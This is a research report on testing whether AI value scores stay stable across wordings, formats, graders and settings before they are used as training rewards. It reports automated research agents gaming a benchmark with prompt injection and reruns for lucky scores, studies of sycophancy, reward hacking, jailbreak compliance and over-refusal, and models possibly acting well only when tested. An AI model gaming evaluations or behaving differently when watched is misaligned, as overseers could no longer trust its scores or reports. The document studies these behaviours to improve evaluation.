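For this check, the developer needs several versions of each question that all mean the same thing. Du and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each question, then checked them with an automatic similarity measure and by hand. They also added versions with spelling mistakes. The model being tested answers every version, and the developer calculates how far the average score shifts from its value with the original wording.

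Suppose a developer plans to raise a benevolence rating by 0.5 points and accepts a shift of up to 0.1 in either direction from changes in wording. Wording could then account for at most a fifth of the planned gain. Both numbers are illustrative, and developers have to choose their own before seeing any results. The score passes if the whole 95% interval for the shift lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It fails if the whole interval lies outside that range, and any other result is inconclusive.

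| Average shift | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | Passes |
| 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 | Inconclusive |
| 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Fails |

An ordinary significance test would not distinguish the shifts of 0.03 and 0.06, because both intervals include zero. It would flag a shift of 0.05 (interval 0.02 to 0.08), which is probably real but too small to matter. The shift of 0.30 is a serious problem, because changing the wording alone produces 60% of the planned gain.

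If the result is inconclusive, the test needs more questions. If the shifts for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.36, then 200 questions give an interval of about ±0.05. With 25 questions, it is about ±0.14, so the score could not pass even if the measured shift were exactly zero. Chen and colleagues' minimum is therefore too low for this test. Repeating the same 25 questions helps only a little, because the effect of rewording differs from question to question.

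Two published rules show how a tolerance can be too strict or too loose. Han and Kim tried a filter that rejected a rewritten prompt if it caused any net increase in violations on any requirement. In three runs, the filter rejected even the unchanged original prompt, because one or two answers came out differently the second time. Chen and colleagues used a looser rule to check whether training had damaged a model's general abilities. They rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, so drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. They acknowledge that this rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

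Large shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so the developer should look at individual questions too.

Running the test on two models that differ in the value also shows whether the wording changes the gap between their scores. The same tolerance can apply to that change.

A score should pass in every wording tested, not just on average. Testing more wordings makes a good score more likely to fail one by chance, without making a bad score more likely to pass by luck. A longer list of wordings therefore needs more questions.

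### Option order, scale direction and reverse-worded items

The developer presents each pair of options in both orders and each rating scale in both directions, and words half of the questionnaire items in reverse. The averages must then pass the same equivalence test. Reversing the scale exposes a bias toward high numbers, because a model with that bias looks benevolent when 6 means "very much like me" and callous when 6 means "not at all like me".

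For choices, the developer should check the averages and also count how often the model chooses the same action in both orders. A model that always picks the second option scores 50% for every value once the order is balanced, which looks like a moderate preference but contains no information. That model would choose the same action in both orders 0% of the time, and a model choosing at random would do so 50% of the time. A reasonable illustrative minimum is 80%.

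Llama-3-8B would clearly fail a check that changes the order of the options. When Du and colleagues did this, its choice of action matched its original choice in only 44.6% of cases. They traced this to a preference for the second option. Changing only the labels, such as replacing letters with numbers, left about 87% of its answers the same.

Averaging over a balanced questionnaire cancels agreement bias, so occasional contradictions between opposite items are tolerable. But if a model agrees with both items in most opposite pairs, its self-ratings contain little information about the value, and balancing cannot restore it. The developer then needs a different type of answer from the model.

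### Ratings, choices and free text

To compare scores across answer types, the developer can measure the same value with all three types in a group of models and correlate the results. A tolerance in points doesn't work here because the answer types use different scales. As an illustrative minimum, scores for the same value from any two answer types should have a correlation of at least 0.5, and should correlate more strongly than scores for two different values from the same answer type.

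This check is a coarse filter because, with 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. A developer with access to fewer models can create versions of one model with more or less of the value and check whether the three scores change together.

Free text needs its own repeatability test before the comparison. When Du and colleagues asked for written opinions, Mistral-7B took the same stance in all ten answers on only 10% of the questionnaire items, although its ratings had never changed. For the other three models, the figure was between 23% and 57.5%. Part of this inconsistency comes from answers that repeated the question without expressing an opinion.

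A score that agrees only weakly with scores from other answer types can't replace them, so the developer should combine it with them. Training on the score may still be useful. Jagadeesh and colleagues improved many alignment evaluations that had correlated only weakly across earlier models.

### Chat, tool use and other languages

For the next check, the developer places the same decisions in the settings where people will use the model. A dilemma about helping a colleague can appear as a test question, a request for advice in a chat, or a task in which the model controls a calendar and can free up time for the colleague. The developer also tests translations.

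A model's scores may reasonably differ between the test questions and the calendar tasks, so the pass rule is based on the gap between two versions of the model. Suppose the ordinary version picks the benevolent action in 70% of test questions and a deliberately less benevolent version picks it in 40%. If the rule required at least half of this 30-point gap to remain, for example, the ordinary version would have to score at least 15 percentage points higher on the calendar tasks.

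The developer has to run this check on the model that will be trained, because a setting that makes no difference to one model may have a large effect on another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a blinded test of three leading models with four surrounding prompts. One prompt, which explicitly told the model to help users verify its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

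Users also disagree with models in chats. Du and colleagues had each model discuss its choices with a copy of itself that argued for the other option. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the dilemmas after a single round. A good argument can justify a change, so the developer should test weak arguments separately. If the model changes its choice just as often in response to those, a score from single questions doesn't describe how it behaves in conversation.

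A fluent speaker should check that each translation keeps the situation the same. Duties to relatives, for example, may differ between cultures, so a question about them may call for a different answer. The developer should also test the grader in each language, since the grader's errors could otherwise look like a change in the model. If a score fails in one setting, the developer can either add a score from that setting or stop making claims about that setting.

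### Grader stability

To test the grader separately from the model, the developer edits a fixed set of answers without changing their meaning and has the grader mark both versions. For each type of edit, the shift in marks must pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of one fifth of the planned gain on the grader's own scale.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, carried out a similar test on 26 reward models. They measured how confidently each one preferred the better of two answers:

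confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(better) − R(worse)))

If a reward model scores the better answer 2 points above the worse one, the confidence in that ranking is 88%. If the difference is 1 point, the confidence is 73%. An edit that halves the difference therefore weakens the preference but leaves the ranking correct, so a test that only counts correct rankings would miss the change.

The researchers made five kinds of edits to the prompts, such as adding typing errors and irrelevant web links, and five to the answers, such as substituting synonyms and translating the text. On chat questions, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, and substituting synonyms did so for 20. The reward models were less stable in chat and safety than in mathematics and programming, which is a concern for value scores. A few edits may have changed more than style,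 since one expanded the answer into a more detailed version.

Zang and colleagues then chose five of the more stable reward models and five of the less stable ones. With each, they trained one language model on ordinary data and another on data containing such edits. The less stable the reward model was, the worse the second language model did compared with the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Selecting stable and unstable examples tends to inflate a correlation, so the exact figure means little, but the result is still useful evidence that a reward model's instability carries over into training.

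Zang and colleagues fail a reward model only if the loss of confidence is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses, so an unstable model can pass if the test has too few examples. They say that the margin has no universal default.

A score can be stable under edits and still be wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated marks with human judgments on a representative sample. *RUBAS* (2026) applies this to a training reward for the safety of AI agents. Language models wrote the marking criteria, people revised them, and the researchers compared the marks from the two versions on 200 training examples. For GPT-5.1, the best of the three models tested, the average difference was 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria five times, the resulting marks differed from one another by about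 as much (0.120). The human revisions mostly made the criteria stricter, so without them, training would probably have rewarded some answers too generously.

If a grader fails, the developer should replace it or train it further, for example on paraphrased answers. The developer should then repeat the test with answers about the value being scored, because the repair that Wu and colleagues tried did not help on safety.

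### Sensitivity

A score that gave every model the same number would pass every stability test, so the developer also has to show that the score falls when a model has less of the value. The developer can make a less benevolent version of a model by instructing it to put its own task ahead of other people's needs, or by fine-tuning a copy on inconsiderate answers. This version should score lower than the original in every format, with a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero.

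Suppose the less benevolent version's self-rating falls from 5.0 to 3.2, but its written advice gets the same marks as before. Either the grader doesn't detect inconsiderate advice, or the instruction changed only the model's self-description. Earlier experiments with personas make the second explanation plausible. To decide between the two, people can compare pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote them. If they notice a difference, the grader is at fault. If they don't, the developer needs a stronger way to change the model's behaviour.

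Developers can also test a score by changing individual questions. Lin describes an experiment on "faux pas" stories, in which somebody says something hurtful without knowing the relevant facts. LLaMA2-70B passed the standard test by answering that the speaker didn't know, but it failed to distinguish stories that implied the speaker did know from neutral ones. It had passed because it gave the same answer regardless of the content. For benevolence, the developer could change a dilemma so that the neighbour no longer needs help. A model that still chooses to give up a Saturday to help is probably reacting to the word "neighbour" and not to anybody's needs.

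The score should also stay roughly the same when the developer weakens an unrelated value. Otherwise it may be measuring something broader, such as general politeness or ability.

### Empty strategies

An empty strategy is a way to earn a good score without considering the question. The developer can test many such strategies without running a model, by writing short programs that always agree, always refuse, always choose the first option or always give the highest rating. None of these programs should outscore the untrained model. If one does, training can raise the score by teaching the model that program's strategy.

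The score from always giving the same answer depends on how the questions are balanced. On a scale from 1 to 6, always answering 6 scores a perfect 6.0 if every item points in the same direction. If a quarter of the items are reverse-worded, it scores 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75, which is still higher than an untrained model's average of 4.6. If half are reverse-worded, it scores 3.5, the middle of the scale. Likewise, always choosing the first option scores 60% if the benevolent action comes first in 60% of the dilemmas.

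For free-form answers, the developer can test the grader by submitting the same warmly worded paragraph in response to every question. The paragraph might express sympathy and suggest talking things over. A grader that gives it high marks is rewarding tone instead of considerate advice.

A check for refusal needs questions on which refusing is wrong. Chen and colleagues told their automated researchers that refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim could not raise the score, and one of their measures of made-up facts also checked whether the answer was useful. A researcher who proposed a method for the same study applied a similar idea to honesty, training the model on prompts in which the user pushes it towards a false answer and others in which the user pushes it towards the true one. Without the second kind, a model could do well by contradicting every user.

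### From results to a decision

Some failures are more serious than others. A score that fails the sensitivity check in every format is useless, however stable it is. A score that is sensitive but slightly biased can still show whether a model is getting worse, as long as nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between trained versions. The same is true of a score already close to its maximum, since it can still fall. For the remaining failures, the decision depends on whether the developer can remove the cause.

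| Decision | Results of the checks | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Train on it | It passes every check with this model and this grader | Keep at least one format out of training |
| Repair it | Unusable answers, too much noise, an inconclusive interval, unbalanced items, an unstable grader or a successful empty strategy | Remove the cause and rerun every check that the repair could affect |
| Combine it with other scores | It is stable and sensitive in its own format but agrees weakly with other answer types or fails in one setting | Add scores for the missing formats and settings, then test the combination |
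| Use it only for monitoring | The untrained model scores above 0.9, a bias remains after repair, or the score is sensitive only in some formats | Track changes in the formats where it works and keep it out of training |

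## How should the score be built and rechecked once training starts?

A score can pass every check before training and still lose its invariance during training, because the model can develop habits that no earlier model had. So before the first run, the developer has to decide which formats to train on, how to combine their scores, and which formats to leave out.

### Dividing the formats

The developer needs three sets of formats. They compute the reward from the trained formats and use the selection formats to choose between checkpoints or training methods. The reserved formats are used for neither, so the developer can test the final choice with them.

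Chen and colleagues kept these roles apart in their experiments with automated researchers. They used the benchmark that the agents had never optimised to pick one of the leading methods for further testing. Because the benchmark had informed that choice, it was no longer an independent test of the chosen method, so they relied on the Petri audits, which had played no part in the choice.

For a benevolence score, the division might look like this:

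| Set | Formats | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Forced choices, graded advice in chat | Reward |
| Selection | Ratings of specific responses, advice in long conversations | Choosing a checkpoint |
| Reserved | Calendar tasks with tools, conversations in which nobody mentions helping | Testing the chosen checkpoint |

Closely related formats, such as paraphrases of one questionnaire, belong in the same set because the same response habit can affect a model's answers to all of them. The reserved formats also need a different grader from the one used in training, preferably people or a model built from another base model.

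An experiment on misleading hints illustrates how a reserved set of new wordings would miss failures caused by a change in position. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". In training, the hint always came before the question. The training worked about as well for new wordings as for familiar ones when the hint came before the answer options, but much less well when it came after them. With one training method, Llama 3.1 8B followed wrong hints 82% less often when they came before the options but only 17% less often when they came after, even among hints that were about equally strong to begin with.

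Settings that resemble earlier training material can matter as much as new ones. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding, it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions. A developer who knows that earlier training material contained bad examples should therefore reserve a setting that resembles it.

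### Combining the trained formats

Different formats have different scales, so the developer first converts each result to headroom closed, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and the best possible score that training removes. The simplest way to combine the results is the arithmetic mean. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. They counted any result at or below the untrained model's as zero, so one such result makes the whole score zero. A third option is the minimum, which keeps only the worst result.

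| Method | Headroom closed in three formats | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on one benchmark | 0.709, −0.119, 0.020 | 0.203 | 0 | −0.119 |
| Even improvement | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.150 |
| One weak format | 0.70, 0.70, 0.02 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.020 |

The first row is the prompt-injection method that Chen and colleagues' agents found when optimising a single benchmark, and the other two rows are invented. The arithmetic mean puts the first method slightly ahead of the second, although almost all of the first method's gain is on the benchmark the agents optimised. The geometric mean and the minimum both rank the method with the even improvement higher.

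The drawback is that training then depends mostly on the hardest or noisiest format. In the last row, raising the weak format's score by 0.02 lifts the geometric mean from 0.214 to 0.270, while the same gain in a strong format lifts it only to 0.216. If the weak format's score falls by 0.02 by chance, the geometric mean drops to zero. The choice of checkpoint could then depend mostly on random variation in one format.

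Formats with little room to improve are especially noisy on this scale. If the untrained model scores 0.9 out of 1, a chance drop of 0.02 counts as −0.20. More questions reduce this noise, but they don't help with a format that is too hard for the model. The developer should exclude such a format before training, because excluding it after seeing the results makes it easy to discard unfavorable ones.

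Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean to rank trained models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, and averaging those rewards amounts to an arithmetic mean. To imitate the geometric mean, a developer can weight each format by one divided by its current headroom closed. In the last row, this gives the weak format 35 times the weight of each strong one. The weights need an upper limit, particularly at the start, when headroom closed is zero for every format.

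A reasonable compromise is to train on the arithmetic mean and reject any checkpoint that is clearly worse than the untrained model in any format. But none of these rules stops a model from learning a separate habit for each format (the a_j in the earlier toy model), so the developer still needs reserved formats.

### Training for consistency

Combining formats rewards good answers in each of them. Consistency training instead teaches the model to behave the same way across versions of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two methods on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has four steps:

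1. Choose a clean prompt, such as a factual question or a plainly harmful request.
2. Write a wrapped version with an addition that shouldn't change the response, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a role-play story.
3. Have the current model respond to the clean prompt, and keep the pair only if the response is acceptable.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt.

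The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), uses the model's internal activations instead of its responses. It trains the activations on the wrapped prompt to match the original model's activations on the clean prompt, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

Irpan and colleagues trained separate versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy and against jailbreaks:

| Test result (%) | Before | BCT | ACT |
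|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't adopt the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Complies with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Complies with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

BCT was much better at stopping jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last test. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests would reduce these refusals. The effect on sycophancy was larger in models that started out worse. For example, after BCT, Gemma 3 4B didn't adopt the user's wrong answer on 74.0% of questions, up from 62.1%.

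For a benevolence score, the clean prompt could be a dilemma with two options, and the wrapped prompt could be the same dilemma with the options reversed and relabelled. If the two prompts produce different types of answer, the developer also has to translate between them, for example by converting advice to help a neighbour into the label of the helpful option.

Consistency training makes a model repeat what it already does, which is harmful if the model behaves badly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 open models that they had deliberately given a fault. BCT and ACT reduced reward hacking by 49 and 55 percentage points. But ACT raised sycophancy by 19 points and BCT raised it by 10, although the BCT increase could be due to chance.

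These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, who started from models that usually answered well when the prompt was clean. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training targets were often sycophantic too. The starting model also mattered in a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, where consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was close to zero.

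Consistency training could make a callous model more consistently callous, which would make its benevolence score look more invariant. The developer should apply this training only to dilemmas in which the original answer is acceptable, and should test the model again afterwards. In nearly all the runs that Africa and Mani checked, compliance with harmful requests also rose, on average from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

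Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore information that it should use. Gupta and colleagues compared four methods, including BCT and ACT, and found that hints naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints naming a wrong one. They tried to fix this in BCT by considering whether the hint was correct when choosing the training answers, but this change mostly weakened the training. Placing hints at several positions made the training work on hints at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the effect at the original position, and it didn't help the model distinguish good hints from bad ones.

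A model trained to ignore users' remarks about a dilemma might also ignore the news that the neighbour has already found help. The developer should therefore repeat the sensitivity check after consistency training, using additions that ought to change the answer. Gupta and colleagues point to one more promising method, by Wang and colleagues (2026), who gave models hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. The models continued to benefit from correct hints.

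### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how much of a gain extends beyond the trained formats:

transfer ratio = average headroom closed in reserved formats / average headroom closed in trained formats

Suppose a developer trains a model on forced choices and graded advice, with these results:

| Format | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices (trained) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
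| Graded advice (trained) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Calendar tasks (reserved) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary conversation (reserved) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The average gain is 0.45 in the trained formats and 0.18 in the reserved ones, so the transfer ratio is 0.18 / 0.45, or 0.40. Part of each gain may come from additional training of any kind. If a control model trained on the same prompts without the benevolence reward gains 0.05 in the trained formats and 0.03 in the reserved ones, subtracting those gains changes the ratio to 0.15 / 0.40, or about 0.38.

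Published ratios vary widely. For the prompt-injection method in the first row of the earlier table, the two benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised average −0.05, which gives a ratio of −0.07. Jagadeesh and colleagues' training on beneficial traits raised the score on similar conversations by 20.1 points and the average across 53 independent evaluations by 9.1, a ratio of about 0.45. For the 16 evaluations based on real conversations, the ratio was about 0.18. The last two ratios are rough because they use raw points instead of headroom.

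The ratio needs a confidence interval, which is often wide. If the interval for the reserved gain in the example runs from 0.06 to 0.30, the ratio could be from 0.13 to 0.67, even before allowing for error in the trained gain. A developer who had required a ratio of at least 0.25 would have to call this result inconclusive and test more questions.

Developers should report the gain in reserved formats alongside the ratio, because a higher ratio doesn't always mean a more useful method. A method that gains 0.10 in reserved formats with a ratio of 0.80 is less useful than one that gains 0.18 with a ratio of 0.40, provided the second has no worse side effects. When the two gains it compares are close to zero, the ratio is meaningless. Developers should also report each reserved format separately, because a good average can hide a failure in one of them.

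### A rewording test after training

A study of random sampling shows both the value and the limits of a rewording test. Language models are bad at producing random numbers from a requested distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 models to do this better, using one fixed wording for every request. One training method gave the models the full target distribution, and the other gave them numbers drawn from it.

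To check whether the models had only learned to react to the wording, the researchers tested them on 18 new requests in four versions. One used the original wording, one listed the parameters in a structured data format, one began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and one was phrased as a question. They measured how far the model's probabilities were from the target, with 0 as a perfect match. With either training method, the worst result after training was better than the best result before it in all 12 models.

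In Qwen3 14B, training with the full distribution reduced the error under the original wording from 4.14 to 0.34, closing 92% of the headroom. It closed an average of 90% under the other three versions, so the transfer ratio across wordings is about 0.98. Smaller models were less stable. After training on drawn numbers, Qwen3 1.7B had an error of 1.10 with the structured data format, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 for the other versions.

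Transfer to other tasks was less complete. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models to write medical multiple-choice questions and spread the correct answers evenly across A, B, C and D. In Qwen3 14B, the distance from an even distribution fell from 0.284 to 0.184, which is 35% of the possible improvement. The ratio for this task is therefore about 0.38, though it compares two different measures of error. The same training brought no improvement in Qwen3 8B.

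GPT-OSS 20B appeared to improve even more, from 0.166 to 0.061, but the 0.061 covers only the 21% of its questions that still had a usable layout, down from 100%. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems also fell from 62% to 2%, while Qwen3 14B's rose slightly. A developer who stopped after the rewording test would have missed both drops.

### Reusing a reserved test

A reserved format gradually becomes less useful when a developer uses it to choose between models. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. The best of several candidates has probably been lucky, and more rounds of testing give more opportunities for luck. Later candidates also build on earlier results, so they gradually adapt to the test's questions.

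Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to reveal only whether a candidate was accepted, never its score, and to demand stronger evidence as the search continues. In round t, after p earlier acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison may have an error probability of at most

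δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the accepted risk of even one false improvement in the whole search, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to distribute p acceptances over the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.0016 in the first round. In the tenth round, after three acceptances, δ is less than one in ten billion.

The test therefore becomes less sensitive with use. If it has 2,000 questions and a candidate's results differ from the current model's on 10% of them, the smallest improvement it reliably detects rises from about 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 4.9 in the tenth. The tenth-round figure is about 4.0 if the developer uses other data to choose one candidate per round and tests only that one. With 200 questions, improvements would have to be roughly three times as large to be reliably detected.

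Sun and colleagues tried this in a search where a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. Their method accepted no such changes, and the final program was about as good as those produced by the best alternatives.

In practice, reuse often does less damage than this theory allows for. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes studies that replaced well-known test sets with new ones. Accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a less restrictive remedy of repeatedly splitting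 the questions into one part for choosing a candidate and another for evaluating it.

All of this concerns overfitting to particular questions. Sun and colleagues' guarantee applies to new questions of the same kind, so a search on multiple-choice dilemmas could accept a change that improves performance on new multiple-choice dilemmas but not in any other format. The developer therefore still needs a reserved format. The simplest policy is to use each reserved format once, on the checkpoint that the developer intends to release. If the result leads to another round of training, the developer moves that format to the selection set and reserves a new one.

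### Should training cover more situations?

Reserving a format is still difficult because a good one would usually also be good training material. Supporters of a broader training set would include rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, and vary their context, length and details. They argue that developers shouldn't train a model on everyday chat and hope that its good behaviour extends to these decisions. Even a small share of the training data may be enough. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, 5% of the mixture improved results on most of the 53 independent evaluations.

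Critics answer that nobody knows which kinds of variety matter, and that there are far too many possible situations to cover. A model trained on many examples of honesty might still learn to be honest only when somebody can check. Artificial scenarios might also teach it to recognise tests. Some critics cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they believe became better at recognising tests because of such training.

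Another objection is that a developer who already has a process for generating good decisions in many situations could use it directly instead of training on its output. Supporters reply that running the process for every decision is slower and more expensive, and that a capable model may disregard instructions in a prompt more easily than what it has learned in training.

The experiments favour broader training. Optimising several benchmarks worked much better than optimising one, and in the toy model the disposition accounts for a larger share of the gain when the formats are more varied. The objections apply most strongly to training on every available format. A model trained on all of them may well be better than one trained on most of them, but the developer would have no independent way to check.

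Holding out different formats in turn is a partial solution. With four families of formats, the developer trains four copies of the model, leaving a different family out of each, and measures the transfer ratio to the missing family. If all four ratios are acceptable, the developer trains the final model on all four families. This takes five training runs instead of one, and it tests the training method rather than the final model, so the developer should still keep at least one setting out of all five runs.

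## Can a score pass every check and still be the wrong target?

Critics of strict invariance in human surveys find it too demanding. For training targets, it can also be too weak, because a fully invariant score can still reward the wrong behaviour. The grader may reward something other than the value, and some answers ought to change with the situation. The model may also have no single disposition to measure, or all the tests may share a feature that real use lacks.

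### A grader that rewards moralising

Suppose a grader marks written advice for benevolence from 0 to 10 and gives two undeserved points to any answer that lectures the user about kindness. A user asks whether to help a neighbour move house the day before an exam, and the model suggests offering a few hours the day after. That is considerate advice, and it scores higher if it opens with a paragraph on why good people put others first. The grader's marks might look like this:

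| Advice | Without a lecture | With a lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 6 | 8 |
| Inconsiderate | 3 | 5 |

An untrained model that always gives considerate advice and lectures in one answer out of five averages 6.4. If training makes it lecture every time, the average rises to 8.0 in every format that this grader marks, including the reserved ones. The transfer ratio is a perfect 1.0, although the advice hasn't improved. The model has acquired a disposition to moralise that shows across formats.

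Most of the checks would miss this. Rewording the questions doesn't change what the grader rewards, and the edits that test a grader's stability preserve an answer's meaning, so they leave the lecture in place. The score also passes the sensitivity check, since a version of the model that gives inconsiderate advice without lecturing gets only 3. The check for empty strategies can miss the problem too, because a program that submits the same lecture for every question might earn 4 points, less than the untrained model's 6.4.

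Grading the same advice with and without a lecture would reveal the two points, but only a developer who already suspects moralising would think of doing it. A more general check is to train the model briefly and have people compare answers from before and after, without knowing which is which. If the grader's average has risen by 1.6 points and people see no improvement, the score is the wrong target. Some people also like answers that moralise, so the developer should ask the people comparing answers concrete questions, such as whether the user now knows what to do and whether the neighbour would be better off.

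The name of a value can hide the same problem. In an interim research note, a researcher who signs as Tim used a public collection of 43,960 chat questions, in which a language model marks each answer for two competing values. One question was about how to recover deleted files for a police investigation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and its answer scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice". It is unclear whether refusing serves justice here, so it is also unclear what a higher mark would mean. Tim recommends reading the questions attached to a label to find out what it covers.

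The invariance checks are still worth running, because they catch a different error, but people have to decide what counts as benevolent advice.

### When the answer should change

People express different values with different people. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied 79 chat logs from 18 people and used a language model to mark each conversation for Schwartz's ten values. Using only these marks, a classifier matched new conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing. With four relationships, for example, a guess is right 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3), so doubling the odds gives 40%. The differences between relationships also tended to match what participants had described before seeing any results.

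Some of these differences may come from the topics, since people discuss deadlines with colleagues and birthdays with relatives. Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others. Such differences are consistent with Schwartz's theory, in which a person's general priorities are fairly stable but a value influences action when the situation makes it relevant.

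A model that behaves identically with everyone may be missing relevant differences between people rather than applying a value consistently. To tell changes in format from changes in situation, a developer can ask whether a change gives someone who holds the value a reason to act differently. The reason might be a person's needs, knowledge, age or role, or what the user has asked for. If nobody can name a reason, the answer should stay the same. Otherwise, the developer writes down which part of the answer should change, and in which direction, and tests for that. Before testing any model, two people can sort the changes independently and set aside those they disagree about.

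| Change to the dilemma about moving house | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| The helpful option moves from A to B | None |
| The neighbour's name changes | None |
| The user makes spelling mistakes | None |
| The neighbour has already found enough help | The model recommends helping less often |
| The user is recovering from back surgery | The model suggests help that involves no lifting |
| The user wants a selfish character's reply for a novel | The reply may be selfish |

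With the right criterion, a score can stay stable even when the answers differ widely. Suppose a child, a doctor and a novelist each ask about a serious illness. The child needs a short, gentle explanation, the doctor needs survival figures, and the novelist wants a scene in which a physician lies to a patient. A grader that counts false statements would mark the scene as dishonest, but one that judges answers by whether they are likely to leave the user with a false belief about the illness could give all three the same high mark.

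The doctor is a harder case than this suggests, because the model can't verify the user's claim. If someone who claims to be a doctor asks at what dose a sedative becomes dangerous, a full answer protects patients if the claim is true but could help somebody harm themselves if it is false. The claim is still a reason to answer differently, but for information printed in every package leaflet, it should probably change only the vocabulary. For more dangerous details, sensible people will disagree about how much weight it deserves. Invariance tests can't settle this, so the developer needs a policy for such prompts before including them in a reward.

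### Is there one disposition to measure?

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' preferences stay the same across situations by giving them the same choices during different writing tasks. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two options for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before each choice and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

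In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested every pair of contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of these tests. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B alone. For that model, paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in only 10% of tests, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance would produce. These percentages show how often the researchers could detect a difference, but they are a poor guide to its size.

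The other main experiment covered 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved in different regions and the model's own shutdown. The overall order barely changed with context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the list included extremes such as nuclear war, which models rank in about the same place whatever they are writing.

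The researchers also calculated exchange rates, meaning how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of about 1.55. But some of the shifts matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

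Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the context changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post may pick the option that suits the post, much as it would write selfish dialogue for a novelist. Some of the variation across contexts may therefore be appropriate.

On one view, models have stable values and these differences are mostly noise. Mazeika and colleagues, whose work the study re-examines, fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes for 23 models. The utilities were more coherent in larger models and changed little under rephrasing and translation into seven languages.

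Tim's note gives this view qualified support. For each model, Tim estimated a strength θ (theta) for each of 3,302 values, so that

P(A wins over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

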